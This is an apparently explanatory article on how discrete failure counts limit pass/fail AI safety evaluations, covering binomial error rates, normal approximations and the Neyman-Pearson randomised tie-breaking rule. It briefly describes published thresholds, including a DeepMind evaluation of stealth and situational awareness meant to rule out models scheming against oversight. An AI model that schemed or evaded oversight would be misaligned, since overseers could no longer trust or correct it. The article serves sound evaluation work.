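# Randomised Tie-Breaking in Pass/Fail AI Safety Evaluations: What the Neyman-Pearson Result Implies When Test Outcomes Are Discrete

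## How a safety evaluation becomes a statistical test

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a set of trials run to find out whether the model does, or could do, something harmful. For example, an evaluation might check whether a chatbot gives out instructions for making a poison or whether a coding agent can break into a server. The results help developers decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. In many evaluations, the evaluator runs the model on a fixed set of tasks, counts the bad outcomes and compares the count with a limit chosen beforehand to decide whether the model passes or fails.

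Statisticians call a procedure of this kind a hypothesis test. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the central result about such tests in 1933. Their lemma identifies the rule that catches as many bad models as possible for a given rate of wrongly failing good ones. In a small evaluation whose outcome is a count, the best rule may settle one borderline count by a random draw, so two models with identical results could receive different verdicts.

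### Items, failures and the pass mark

Suppose an evaluation has 20 items, each a trial with a yes-or-no outcome, such as a harmful request that the model ought to refuse. A failure is an item on which the model does the wrong thing. The count is the number of failures, a whole number from 0 to 20. The pass mark is the highest count at which a model passes. If the pass mark is 3, a model passes with three failures but not with four.

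The failure count matters only as evidence about the model's failure rate, *p*, which is the share of all such requests on which it would fail. The evaluator wants to know *p* because users will send the model far more than 20 requests. A model that fails on 5% of requests in the long run will often get through 20 without failing, and will occasionally fail on three or four.

Suppose the evaluator regards a failure rate of *p*₀ = 5% as tolerable and a rate of *p*₁ = 20% as unacceptable. Either verdict would be defensible for a model whose rate falls between these two, and the test offers no guarantee about such models. Suppose also that the evaluator is willing to fail a tolerable model 5% of the time. This allowance is the target rate, usually written α (alpha). It equals *p*₀ here only by coincidence, since *p*₀ is a model's failure rate and α is how often the evaluator may wrongly fail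 a tolerable model.

The link between failure rate and count is the binomial distribution. If each of *n* items has the same chance *p* of a failure, and the outcome of one item has no bearing on another, then the probability of exactly *k* failures is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two factors give the probability of one particular pattern of *k* failures and *n* − *k* successes. C(n, k), read "n choose k", is the number of such patterns. For three failures in 20 items there are 1,140 patterns. At a failure rate of 5%, each pattern has probability 0.05³ × 0.95¹⁷, or about 0.000052, so the total probability of three failures is about 6.0%. At a failure rate of 20%, it is 20.5%. The calculation relies on the strong assumption that items are independent, which can be false when items resemble one another or when the model attempts the same item repeatedly.

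| Failures in 20 items | Probability if *p* = 5% | Probability if *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 21.8% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 37.0% |

The two columns overlap. Two failures are fairly common for a tolerable model and not rare for an unacceptable one, so some verdicts will be wrong wherever the evaluator puts the pass mark.

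### Two kinds of error

A test starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the results would be surprising if it were true. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the model is acceptably safe, meaning its failure rate is 5% or lower. The alternative is that the rate is 20% or higher.

The evaluator can then make two kinds of error. Failing a model that is acceptably safe is a false alarm, or type I error. Passing a model whose failure rate is unacceptable is a miss, or type II error. The power of a rule is the probability that it fails a model whose failure rate is unacceptable, so power and the miss rate add to 100%.

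A rule that raises the alarm at four or more failures flags a model with a 5% failure rate 1.6% of the time and a model with a 20% failure rate 58.9% of the time. It misses the second model 41.1% of the time, which makes it a poor detector, mostly because the test has so few items.

The null hypothesis covers every failure rate from zero to 5%, so the rule does not have just one false-alarm rate. A model that fails on 2% of items would trigger a false alarm only 0.06% of the time. The size of the test is the highest false-alarm rate within the null, which here occurs when the model's failure rate is exactly 5%. The level is a ceiling that the size must not exceed. The rule above has size 1.6%, so it is a valid level-5% test. Its size is less than a third of what the level allows, and no pass mark on 20 items gives a size of exactly 5%.

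These percentages describe the rule over many uses, not the chance that a particular verdict is wrong. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, where 990 have a 5% failure rate and ten have a 20% rate, the rule would raise about 22 alarms. About 16 of them would be false, despite the 1.6% false-alarm rate, because tolerable models are so much more common in this group.

### Which way the null points

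The null hypothesis can also be that the model is unsafe, for example that its failure rate is 20% or higher. The evaluator then passes the model only if its results would be unlikely for a model that bad. In this setup, a type I error is passing an unsafe model, and a type II error is failing a safe one.

The choice of null hypothesis can change the verdict. With the same 20 items and 5% ceiling on type I errors, but with "unsafe" as the null, a model with a 20% failure rate would have no failures 1.2% of the time and at most one failure 6.9% of the time. Because 6.9% is over the ceiling, a model can pass only if it has no failures. A model with one, two or three failures would therefore pass the first test and fail the second, though both tests hold type I error to 5% and use the same responses. The stricter test would pass a model with a tolerable 5% failure rate only 35.8% of the time.

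The difference is starker in a smaller evaluation. With five items and "safe" as the null, a test at the 5% level can flag a model that fails two or more, but a model with a 20% failure rate would still pass about 74% of the time. With "unsafe" as the null, even a perfect score on five items can't clear the model, because a model with a 20% failure rate has a 33% chance of getting one. When the evidence is weak, the test keeps the null hypothesis. The choice of null therefore determines whether the evaluator must show that the model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is not.

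From here on, unless stated otherwise, the null hypothesis is that the model is acceptably safe. "False alarm" always means failing an acceptable model. This convention keeps the terms consistent and is not a recommendation about where the burden of proof should lie. For severe harms, there is a good case for taking the null hypothesis to be that the model is not acceptably safe. The same calculations apply once the labels are swapped.

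### Thresholds that developers have published

Real evaluations often have counts no larger than those in the example. Many of them measure dangerous capabilities, so solved challenges take the place of the failures above, and a high score is cause for concern.

Anthropic's *System Card* (November 2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes several evaluations with numerical thresholds. One used 45 problems, each estimated to take more than an hour, from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software engineering tasks. The threshold was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials. The model solved 21 problems (46.7%) and would have needed 23 to exceed the threshold. On a second evaluation, a suite of AI research tasks, the model's weighted average score was 0.604, against a threshold of 0.6. In a third, specialists wrote laboratory plans for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic had registered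 in advance that a more than twofold improvement over an internet-only group would be an important signal, and the improvement was 1.97-fold.

Results this close to the threshold may depend partly on luck. If we roughly treat the software problems as a single run of 45 independent items, a model with a long-run pass rate of exactly 50% would solve 21 or fewer about 38% of the time. Averaging over ten trials removes some of that luck, but not the part that comes from which 45 problems are in the set.

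Anthropic called these marks "a useful reference point" for a determination that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its safety policy, make on all the evidence. A low score on what it called a "rule-out" evaluation shows that the model lacks a capability, while a high score means only that the evaluation cannot rule the capability out. A "rule-in" evaluation is designed to show that the model has the capability, and usually has a higher threshold. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were of the rule-out kind, which resembles a test whose null hypothesis is "unsafe", because the developer needs a low score before it can claim safety on the basis of the evaluation.

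The research suite was a rule-out evaluation for a capability threshold that Anthropic defined as being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model's score of 0.604 passed the mark, so the suite no longer ruled the capability out. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying partly on a survey of 18 staff members who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do that job. The survey's own mark required that fewer than half of the participants believe in full automation and that their median estimate of the productivity gain be below threefold.

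For some evaluations, Anthropic used two thresholds instead of one. On a set of long virology tasks, a score under 50% ruled out the capability being tested, a score over 80% ruled it in, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closer to a mechanical rule. The paper aims to show that current models could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal their developers do not share. It argues that scheming on that scale requires both stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about one's own deployment. The researchers built five challenges to test stealth and eleven to test situational awareness. Their argument holds as long as a model passes fewer than 80%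 of the challenges in at least one of the two sets. Since challenges come in whole numbers, the argument fails only if the model passes at least four of the five stealth challenges and at least nine of the eleven awareness challenges.

Each of those passes depends on a smaller count. Models normally attempted each challenge 50 times, and Phuong and colleagues counted an awareness challenge as passed if the success rate was above 20%, which takes 11 successes in 50. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 15% would pass about 12% of the time. The researchers required a rate above 20% in the main text but at least 20% in the caption to their results, so a model that succeeded in exactly 10 of 50 attempts would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

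For the stealth challenges, they compared models with the better half of a group of human participants, and on two of the five challenges that group had only five people. They described the constants in their rule as "inevitably somewhat arbitrary". The choice of constants matters when a model is close to the thresholds, but it had little effect on the conclusion at the time because the best models passed three awareness challenges and two stealth challenges, far below the thresholds of nine and four. Lowering the 20% mark to 10% would have raised the awareness count only from three to four.

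Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for 12 hard hacking challenges in cybersecurity. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in its attempts, which ranged from 10 to 200. Earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 and crossed the company's alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability level. The 11 include two challenges where the model found an unintended shortcut. Experts counted these because they judged that it could probably have solved them properly. The company then tried 13 harder and more realistic challenges. The model completed none of them from end to end, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the dangerous level.

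Google DeepMind also said that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model as having reached it and applies mitigations. Like Anthropic's rule-out evaluations, this policy counts unclear evidence against the model.

By the autumn of 2026 some of these marks had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, refers to "benchmarks of notable capability" in its biological evaluations. On the long virology tasks the benchmark was a score above 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Another evaluation tested whether the model could design DNA fragments for each of ten pathogens that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. Even the "low concern" mark required the model to meet every grading criterion for all ten pathogens, and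 it met them all for one. In the Opus 4.5 card, success on one pathogen was enough to reach the threshold if the design evaded several screening methods. Anthropic now doubts that the scores are a good indication of whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the evaluation.

For automated AI research, Anthropic did not run its older task-based evaluations on Mythos 5.1. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, so the results were no longer much use as evidence. The company relied mainly on its staff's experience working with the model and on measures of the pace of its AI progress.

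In April 2026, Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its safety framework, which introduced "tracked capability levels". According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. Stealth and situational awareness now have their own tracked level.

None of the pass marks described here came with a target error rate. The developers did publish measures of uncertainty, such as the 95% confidence intervals that Phuong and colleagues put around their success rates. But an interval shows how precisely one score was measured, not how often the whole rule would fail an acceptable model or pass an unacceptable one. To work that out, a developer would have to specify the two rates that the running example assumes, *p*₀ and *p*₁, and calculate how often its rule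 would pass a model at each rate.

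## Why a pass mark on a count misses the target rate

No pass mark on 20 items gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, because failures come in whole numbers, and the probability of each number counts towards the false-alarm rate either in full or not at all.

### The rates that 20 items allow

Take the rule "raise the alarm at *c* or more failures". A model whose failure rate is exactly *p*₀ sets it off with probability

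P(X ≥ c) = P(X = c) + P(X = c + 1) + … + P(X = n)

where each term comes from the binomial formula with *p* = *p*₀. This sum is the size of the rule, and each value of *c* gives one sum. Twenty items therefore allow 22 rules of this kind, from an alarm at zero failures, which fails every model, to an alarm at 21, which never happens. These are the ones that an evaluator might consider:

| Alarm at | False alarms (*p* = 5%) | Power (*p* = 20%) | Misses |
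|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 64.2% | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 or more | 26.4% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 3 or more | 7.55% | 79.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 or more | 1.59% | 58.9% | 41.1% |
| 5 or more | 0.26% | 37.0% | 63.0% |

No pass mark gives an alarm rate between 1.59% and 7.55% for a model with a 5% failure rate. The difference, 5.96 percentage points, is the probability that the model fails exactly three items. Lowering the alarm threshold from four failures to three adds all of that probability to the alarm rate, because a pass mark treats every result with three failures the same way.

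A more complicated rule doesn't help. The probability of exactly three failures is above the 5% allowance, and zero, one and two failures are each more likely. Any rule that uses only the count and stays within 5% must therefore pass a model with three failures, unless it decides that case by a random draw.

The same thing happens in medicine, where small pass/fail trials are common. *Optimizing One-Sample Tests for Proportions in Single- and Two-Stage Oncology Trials* (Hutson, 2025) describes a prostate cancer trial with 15 patients and a null response rate of 5%. The investigators allowed a 10% chance of wrongly declaring the treatment promising. Their rule required at least three responses, which made the actual error rate 3.62%. Requiring only two would have raised it to 17.1%.

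### How slowly the gap closes

More items spread the probability over more counts, so each count carries less of it. With *p*₀ and the target both still at 5%, the rates on either side of the target are:

| Items | Nearest rule below 5% | Nearest rule above 5% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.59% (alarm at 4) | 7.55% (alarm at 3) | 5.96 points |
| 200 | 4.44% (alarm at 16) | 7.81% (alarm at 15) | 3.38 points |
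| 1,000 | 3.84% (alarm at 63) | 5.11% (alarm at 62) | 1.27 points |

When the expected number of failures is reasonably large, the gap is roughly 0.103 / √(*n* *p*₀ (1 − *p*₀)), where the square root is the standard deviation of the count and 0.103 is the height of the standard normal curve at its upper 5% point. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many items, and reducing it to half a percentage point would take about 9,000.

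A narrower gap doesn't always bring the size closer to the target. The 1,000-item test has a smaller gap than the 200-item test but a size further from 5%. *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences*, which compares statistical tests on short sequences, reports the same unevenness. At length 16, the attainable rates nearest to 5% were 1.34% and 7.13%. The lower one rose to 4.80% at length 32, then fell to 4.32% at length 64. At the shortest lengths, the paper draws no conclusion about which of two tests is more powerful, because neither can run at 5%.

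Even a test with many items can still have widely spaced attainable rates when the harm is rare. With 1,000 items and a tolerable failure rate of 0.1%, a model at that rate fails one item on average, as in the running example of 20 items at 5%. The attainable rates are then 8.0% for an alarm at three failures and 1.9% for an alarm at four, a gap about as wide as in that example.

The gap matters more when *p*₀ and *p*₁ are close together. With 200 items, either of the two nearest rules would miss a model with a 20% failure rate less than once in 100,000 evaluations, so the choice between them hardly affects misses. If the unacceptable rate were 10%, the rule below the target would miss 14.3% of models at that rate, and the rule above it would miss 9.3%.

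### What a conservative rule misses

Statisticians call a test conservative when its true type I error rate is below the stated one. Whether this makes an evaluation safer depends on the null hypothesis. When the null is "safe", a conservative test flags fewer models, so it passes more of the dangerous ones. In the running example, keeping the type I error rate within the 5% ceiling doubles the miss rate, from 20.6% to 41.1%.

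The value of the stricter ceiling depends on how common unacceptable models are and how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier hypothetical group of 990 tolerable models and ten unacceptable ones, lowering the alarm threshold from four failures to three would add about 59 false alarms and catch about two more unacceptable models. The change would be worthwhile if a miss did more than about 29 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to believe when the harm is severe, but a 5% ceiling rules out the change without anyone having compared the harms.

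In extreme cases, a conservative threshold never triggers an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that watch an AI agent and warn when its task is likely to fail. The researchers set each alarm threshold to allow false alarms on at most 10% of successful tasks. In 25 of 48 runs, the monitor raised no alert on any test task. These monitors sorted the agent's progress into a few risk states, and successful tasks reached the riskiest state so often that any threshold low enough to raise an alert there would have exceeded the 10% limit.

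A rounding error in an earlier calculation hid part of the problem. Lower-precision arithmetic erased the tiny margin that kept tied scores below the threshold, which raised both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught in several runs. The method worked much better where scores were less bunched on the same values. On one benchmark, a monitor caught 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

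### Why a longer test can be weaker

One would expect 20 items to beat 16. Under a 5% ceiling they don't:

| Items | Alarm at | Size | Power (*p* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 4.29% | 64.8% |
| 17 | 4 | 0.88% | 45.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.59% | 58.9% |
| 22 | 4 | 2.22% | 66.8% |
| 28 | 4 | 4.91% | 84.0% |
| 29 | 5 | 1.36% | 71.6% |

As long as the alarm threshold stays at three failures, each added item gives every model another chance to fail, so the false-alarm rate and power both rise. The false-alarm rate is 4.29% at 16 items, but it would be 5.03% at 17, just over the 5% ceiling, so the evaluator has to raise the threshold to four. That cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.88% and power by almost 20 points. Power climbs again as items are added, but it doesn't pass its 16-item level until 22 items. It keeps rising until 28 items, then falls again at 29.

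The extra items do carry information. An evaluator with 20 items could get the higher power by setting four aside before seeing any results. The 20-item rule is weaker because it uses only 1.59 points of a 5-point allowance, and at this length the unused allowance lowers power by more than the four extra items raise it.

SAS, the statistical software company, gives a worked example about late flights in its documentation. The user wants to show that a new schedule has cut late arrivals from 30% to 20%, with at least 80% power. A sample of 119 flights gives 80.4%. With 122 flights power is down to 76.2%, and only from 130 flights onwards does it stay above 80%. SAS also points out that the peaks fall at the same sample sizes whatever the true rate is, because they depend only on where the critical value changes. An evaluator can therefore find the efficient lengths without settling on *p*₁.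 For a tolerable rate and a target of 5%, they include 7, 16, 28 and 40 items. (A test with a single item hits the target exactly, because *p*₀ and α happen to be equal, but it catches an unacceptable model only one time in five.)

Because of the sawtooth, a test planned with the smallest sample that gives enough power could lose power if a few items are added. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) addresses this problem in an audit of services that resell access to AI models. The audit counts responses that look untypical of the advertised model to check whether a service secretly sends some requests to a cheaper one. The paper defines the required number of queries as the smallest at which power meets the target and continues to meet it for every larger number. By that definition, an evaluator in the running example who wanted 80% power would plan for 33 items,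 because power meets the target at 27 and 28 items but falls below it from 29 to 32.

### Clean runs when the null is "unsafe"

When the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, the jumps in probability that matter are at the lowest failure counts. Suppose the evaluator wants to certify that a model's failure rate is below 5%, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a model at or above that limit. The plan that needs the fewest items passes a model only if it has no failures. A model at the limit completes *n* items without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.10% for 58 items, which is slightly too high, and 4.85% for 59, so 59 items without a failure are enough.

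In general, the plan needs *n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − limit) items, rounded up. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to design tests of how well people work with AI. They want questions that an AI can't pass on its own, so they run the AI on each question repeatedly and count the passes. Five runs without a pass show only that the AI's success rate is below 45%, and ten show that it is below 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes the same 59 runs.

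The earlier five-item test was too short to clear any model. Even ten items without a failure would be too few to show that a failure rate is below 20%, but fourteen would be enough. The blog post *Quantum Statistics* gives the equivalent case with coin tosses. If heads comes up 20% of the time, ten tosses still have a 10.7% chance of producing no heads.

Showing that a harm is rare takes many test items. If a model passes all *n* items, its failure rate is bounded below roughly 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that certifying a harm rate below 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures, and certifying one below 0.1% takes 2,995. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100. The widely used AdvBench has 520. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would pass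 all 520 of them 59.4% of the time.

Here a conservative rule errs on the side of safety, but it fails more good models. A model with a 1% failure rate, well below the 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 59 items without a failure. If the evaluator allows one failure, the test needs 93 items, and the same model passes 76% of the time. The 93-item plan also happens to have a type I error rate of 4.998%, almost exactly its 5% target.

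### Two meanings of "exact"

Statisticians would call all the rules above exact tests, even though most of them miss the target rate. "Exact" means that the error rates are calculated from the true binomial distribution, not from an approximation to it. The 1.59% rate is exact in that sense, but a reader who hears "an exact test at the 5% level" could easily assume that the rate is 5%.

Geyer (2023), in *Fuzzy P-Values and Confidence Intervals*, reserves "exact" for tests that reject a true null with probability α for every choice of α. He suggests "conservative-exact" for tests that guarantee only that the rate is no higher than the target. Tests on continuous measurements, such as the *t* test, can be exact in Geyer's sense, but a non-randomised rule on a count can't. Agresti (2001), in *Exact inference for categorical data*, gives an example comparing two groups of four, where the smallest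 possible *p*-value is 0.014 and the next is 0.243. A conservative-exact test at the 5% level therefore has a true error rate of 1.4%.

### Why normal approximations don't fix it

Many evaluators use the central limit theorem to replace the binomial with a smooth bell curve, on which any target rate is attainable. The gap remains in practice because the real outcomes are still whole numbers.

In the running example, a tolerable model has one failure on average, with a standard deviation of 0.97. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has its upper 5% point at 2.6 failures, so the evaluator would raise the alarm at three and report a size of 5%, when the true size is 7.55%. The standard continuity correction moves the alarm to four failures and the true size to 1.59%. With or without the correction, the evaluator ends up using one of the same two rules and reporting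 the wrong error rate for it.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) studied the confidence intervals from this approximation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The usual formula estimates the spread from the observed results. If a model fails no items, the estimated spread is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Taken literally, one clean item would then certify that the failure rate is below any limit above zero, whereas the exact calculation requires 59 clean items for a 5% limit.

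Bowyer and colleagues also simulated evaluations with independent items, drawing true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For small evaluations, they recommend either the Wilson interval, which computes the spread at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial tails, too wide in practice.

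Two later papers report similar results. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that coverage was consistently below 95% for the usual interval, almost always above 95% for Clopper-Pearson, and mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95% for Wilson. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson and a similar Bayesian interval performed best on simulated yes-or-no data.

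This is good advice for reporting a score, but not for setting a pass mark. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over success rates from 0 to 1, whereas a safety evaluation needs its false-alarm rate to hold at one particular failure rate, often close to zero. For three failures in 20 items, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 5.2% to 36.0%. An evaluator who fails a model whenever the whole interval lies above 5% would fail this one, and would also fail it using the Bayesian interval. That rule has a false-alarm rate of 7.55%, although a 95% interval should err in that direction only 2.5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 3.2%, so the model would pass.

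Agresti found that Wilson-type intervals can have coverage as low as about 84% for some rates near 0 or 1, even in large samples. He recommends exact methods when the error rate must be guaranteed, as in drug approval or a lawsuit. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) likewise provides exact tables for small cancer trials, because designs based on the normal approximation sometimes gave anomalous results.

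When the null hypothesis is that a model is unsafe, a normal approximation can let unsafe models pass more often than the target rate allows. The baseline procedure in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on certifying language models, uses this approximation to set how far below the limit a model's observed failure rate must be to pass. With a 5% limit and a 5% target error rate, the procedure would pass a model that had no failures on 52 items. A model that fails on exactly 5% of requests would get through 52 items without a failure 6.9% of the time.

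## The Neyman-Pearson lemma and the randomised test

An evaluator with 20 items can get any false-alarm rate between 1.59% and 7.55% by deciding the verdict at random when a model has exactly three failures. A model with four or more failures always fails the test, and a model with two or fewer always passes. The evaluator can set the odds of the random draw so that the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that no other rule with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less catches more models with a 20% failure rate.

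### The lemma and its boundary clause

The lemma concerns two fully specified distributions. Write P₀(x) for the probability of outcome *x* under the null hypothesis and P₁(x) for its probability under the alternative. In the running example, these are the binomial probabilities at failure rates of 5% and 20%. The likelihood ratio, L(x) = P₁(x) / P₀(x), is how many times more probable the outcome is under the alternative. (An outcome that is impossible under the null has an infinite ratio.)

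A rule gives each outcome x a probability φ(x) of raising the alarm. A pure rule uses only the values 0 and 1, while a randomised rule may also use values in between. The size of a rule is the sum of φ(x)P₀(x) over all outcomes, and its power is the sum of φ(x)P₁(x).

For any target rate α between 0 and 1, there are a cutoff *c* and a tie probability γ (gamma) that give the following rule a size of exactly α:

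- if L(x) is greater than *c*, raise the alarm;
- if L(x) equals *c*, raise the alarm with probability γ;
- if L(x) is less than *c*, do not raise the alarm.

No rule whose size is α or less has more power than this one.

Short statements of the lemma often omit the middle clause and say only to alarm when the ratio passes a cutoff chosen to make the size equal to α. This usually does no harm for a continuous measurement, because the chance of landing exactly on the cutoff is normally zero. Habiger and Rudra (2026) give the short version in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, then point out that it generally fails for discrete data.

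The original paper has no such clause either. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) called the discrete and continuous cases "quite analogous" for the general argument and then considered only the continuous one.

### The proof

Let φ be the rule above and ψ any rival whose size is at most α. For every outcome *x*,

[φ(x) − ψ(x)] · [P₁(x) − c·P₀(x)] ≥ 0

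If the likelihood ratio is above *c*, the second bracket is positive, and the first can't be negative because φ(x) is 1, the maximum probability. If the ratio is below *c*, the second bracket is negative, and the first can't be positive because φ(x) is 0. If the ratio equals *c*, the second bracket is zero, so the values of the two rules there make no difference.

Now add up these products over all the outcomes. The terms with P₁ become the two rules' powers and the terms with P₀ become their sizes, so

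power of φ − power of ψ ≥ c · (α − size of ψ)

The right-hand side is zero or more because the size of ψ is at most α. Therefore ψ has no more power than φ, which is the lemma's conclusion.

With the cutoff at *c*, every outcome on which φ raises the alarm adds at least *c* points of power for each point of size (the false alarm rate), and every outcome that φ passes would add at most *c*. A rival test of no larger size can only drop outcomes of the first kind or add outcomes of the second, so it loses at least as much power as it gains.

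It remains to find *c* and γ. Rank the outcomes from the highest likelihood ratio to the lowest, and add up their null probabilities until the next step would take the total past α. The ratio at that step is *c*, and γ is the fraction of the step that fits. Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, gives the formula:

γ = (α − P₀(L > c)) / P₀(L = c)

### The test for 20 items

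In the running example, the likelihood ratio rises with every failure:

| Failures | Probability if *p* = 5% | Probability if *p* = 20% | Likelihood ratio | Chance of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.85% | 1.15% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 37.74% | 5.76% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.87% | 13.69% | 0.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.96% | 20.54% | 3.45 | 0.572 |
| 4 | 1.33% | 21.82% | 16.4 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 0.26% | 37.04% | 78 or more | 1 |

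Working up from the bottom of the table, the evaluator can always raise the alarm at four or more failures, which uses 1.59 points of the 5-point allowance. Three failures would cost another 5.96 points, and only 3.41 remain. The tie probability is therefore

γ = (0.0500 − 0.0159) / 0.0596 = 0.572

When a model failed exactly three items, a computer would pick a random number between 0 and 1, and the model would fail the evaluation if the number was below 0.572. The size of this rule is 1.59% + 0.572 × 5.96% = 5.00%. Its power is 58.9% + 0.572 × 20.5% = 70.6%, so it misses 29.4% of models with a 20% failure rate, compared with 41.1% for the non-randomised rule that fails a model only if it fails four or more items.

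Rules that use more than the failure count can't exceed 70.6% either. If items are independent and equally likely to produce a failure, every pattern with three failures has the same likelihood ratio, 3.45, so knowing which items the model failed adds no evidence about which of the two failure rates is true.

The random number gives no evidence about the model. Power rises because the new rule uses the whole false-alarm allowance, applying the unused part to the count that gives the strongest evidence against the model among those the pure rule passes.

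### Filling the allowance

Choosing which outcomes should raise the alarm is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most value into a limited space. *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing* (Brown, 2011) gives the example of a hiker who has $5 to spend on food and wants as many calories as possible. The hiker can buy a candy bar ($2, 200 calories), a bag of nuts ($3, 270 calories), a bag of potato chips ($2, 160 calories) and a box of crackers ($1, 60 calories).

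Suppose the shop has two candy bars. They offer the most calories per dollar, so the hiker buys both and has $1 left. Nuts are the next best value. If the shop will sell a third of a bag, the hiker ends up with 490 calories. If it sells only whole items, the most the hiker can get for $5 is 470 calories, from one candy bar and one bag of nuts.

Including an outcome in the rejection region adds its probability under the null to the test's size, which is capped at α, and its probability under the alternative to the test's power. The likelihood ratio is the power gained per unit of size. A tie probability of 0.572 means that the test rejects the null 57.2% of the time when there are three failures, so this outcome adds 57.2% of its probability under each hypothesis to size and power respectively.

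A pure rule, which must either always or never raise the alarm on a given outcome, can lose far more power than it does in the running example. Dudley constructs a test with three possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 80%, 5% and 15% under the null and 0.8%, 0.2% and 99% under the alternative. The third outcome is the strongest evidence for the alternative, but a pure rule with a size limit of 5% cannot include it, because it occurs 15% of the time under the null. Such a rule can raise the alarm only on the second outcome, which gives it a power of 0.2%. A randomised rule that raises the alarm one third of the time when the third outcome occurs has the same size and a power of 33%.

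Without randomisation, the most powerful test can reject the null on outcomes that favour it, because those may be the only outcomes that fit within the remaining false-positive allowance. The Simon Fraser University course notes *Hypothesis Testing* give an example with three trials, a null success rate of 50%, an alternative of 75% and an allowed false-positive rate of 25%. The most powerful non-randomised rule rejects the null after three successes and also after none, although a run with no successes is eight times as probable under the null as under the alternative. Its power is 28/64. The randomised rule rejects after three successes and, a third of the time, after two, which gives it a power of 36/64.

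The same thing would happen in the running example if the evaluator raised the allowance to 7.4%, just short of the 7.55% needed to raise the alarm at three or more failures. The most powerful pure rule on the count would then fail models with three or more failures, except those with exactly five. Leaving out five frees enough of the allowance to include three, which gives a power of 61.9%, against 58.9% for an alarm at four or more. No evaluator would adopt such a rule. The randomised rule at 7.4% has a power of 78.9%, and under it a model's chance of failing the evaluation never falls as its number of failures rises.

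### Power plotted against size

On a graph with size along the horizontal axis and power up the vertical axis, each pass mark is a single point.

Randomised rules fill in the straight lines between neighbouring points, such as those for an alarm at four failures and an alarm at three. Suppose the evaluator makes the draw before the test rather than after, choosing an alarm at three with probability 0.572 and an alarm at four otherwise. Every count then has the same chance of an alarm as before. The combined rule's size and power are weighted averages of those of the two rules, so its point lies 57.2% of the way along the line from the alarm at four to the alarm at three. Brown derives γ in this way, as the weight that makes the average size equal α.

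The slope of each line is the likelihood ratio of the count that separates its two pass marks. It is 16.4 between an alarm at five and an alarm at four, 3.45 on the next line, then 0.73, and it keeps falling. The lines therefore get flatter from left to right and form a curve that bulges upwards. By the lemma, no rule lies above this curve, which is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

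The graph also shows why the draw has to happen at the boundary count. An evaluator could instead use up the spare 3.41 points by setting a 3.5% probability of failing each model that the four-failure rule passes, whatever its count. The size would again be 5%, but the power would be only 60.3%. This rule lies on the line from the four-failure point to the top right corner of the graph, where every model fails, and that line runs well below the curve.

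Brown plots both kinds of rule for ten tosses of a coin that comes up heads either 50% or 80% of the time. As the allowance grows, the power of the pure rules rises in steps, while that of the randomised rules rises continuously. At an allowance of 10%, the best threshold rule has a power of 67.8% and the randomised rule has a power of 75.6%.

### Longer tests stop losing power

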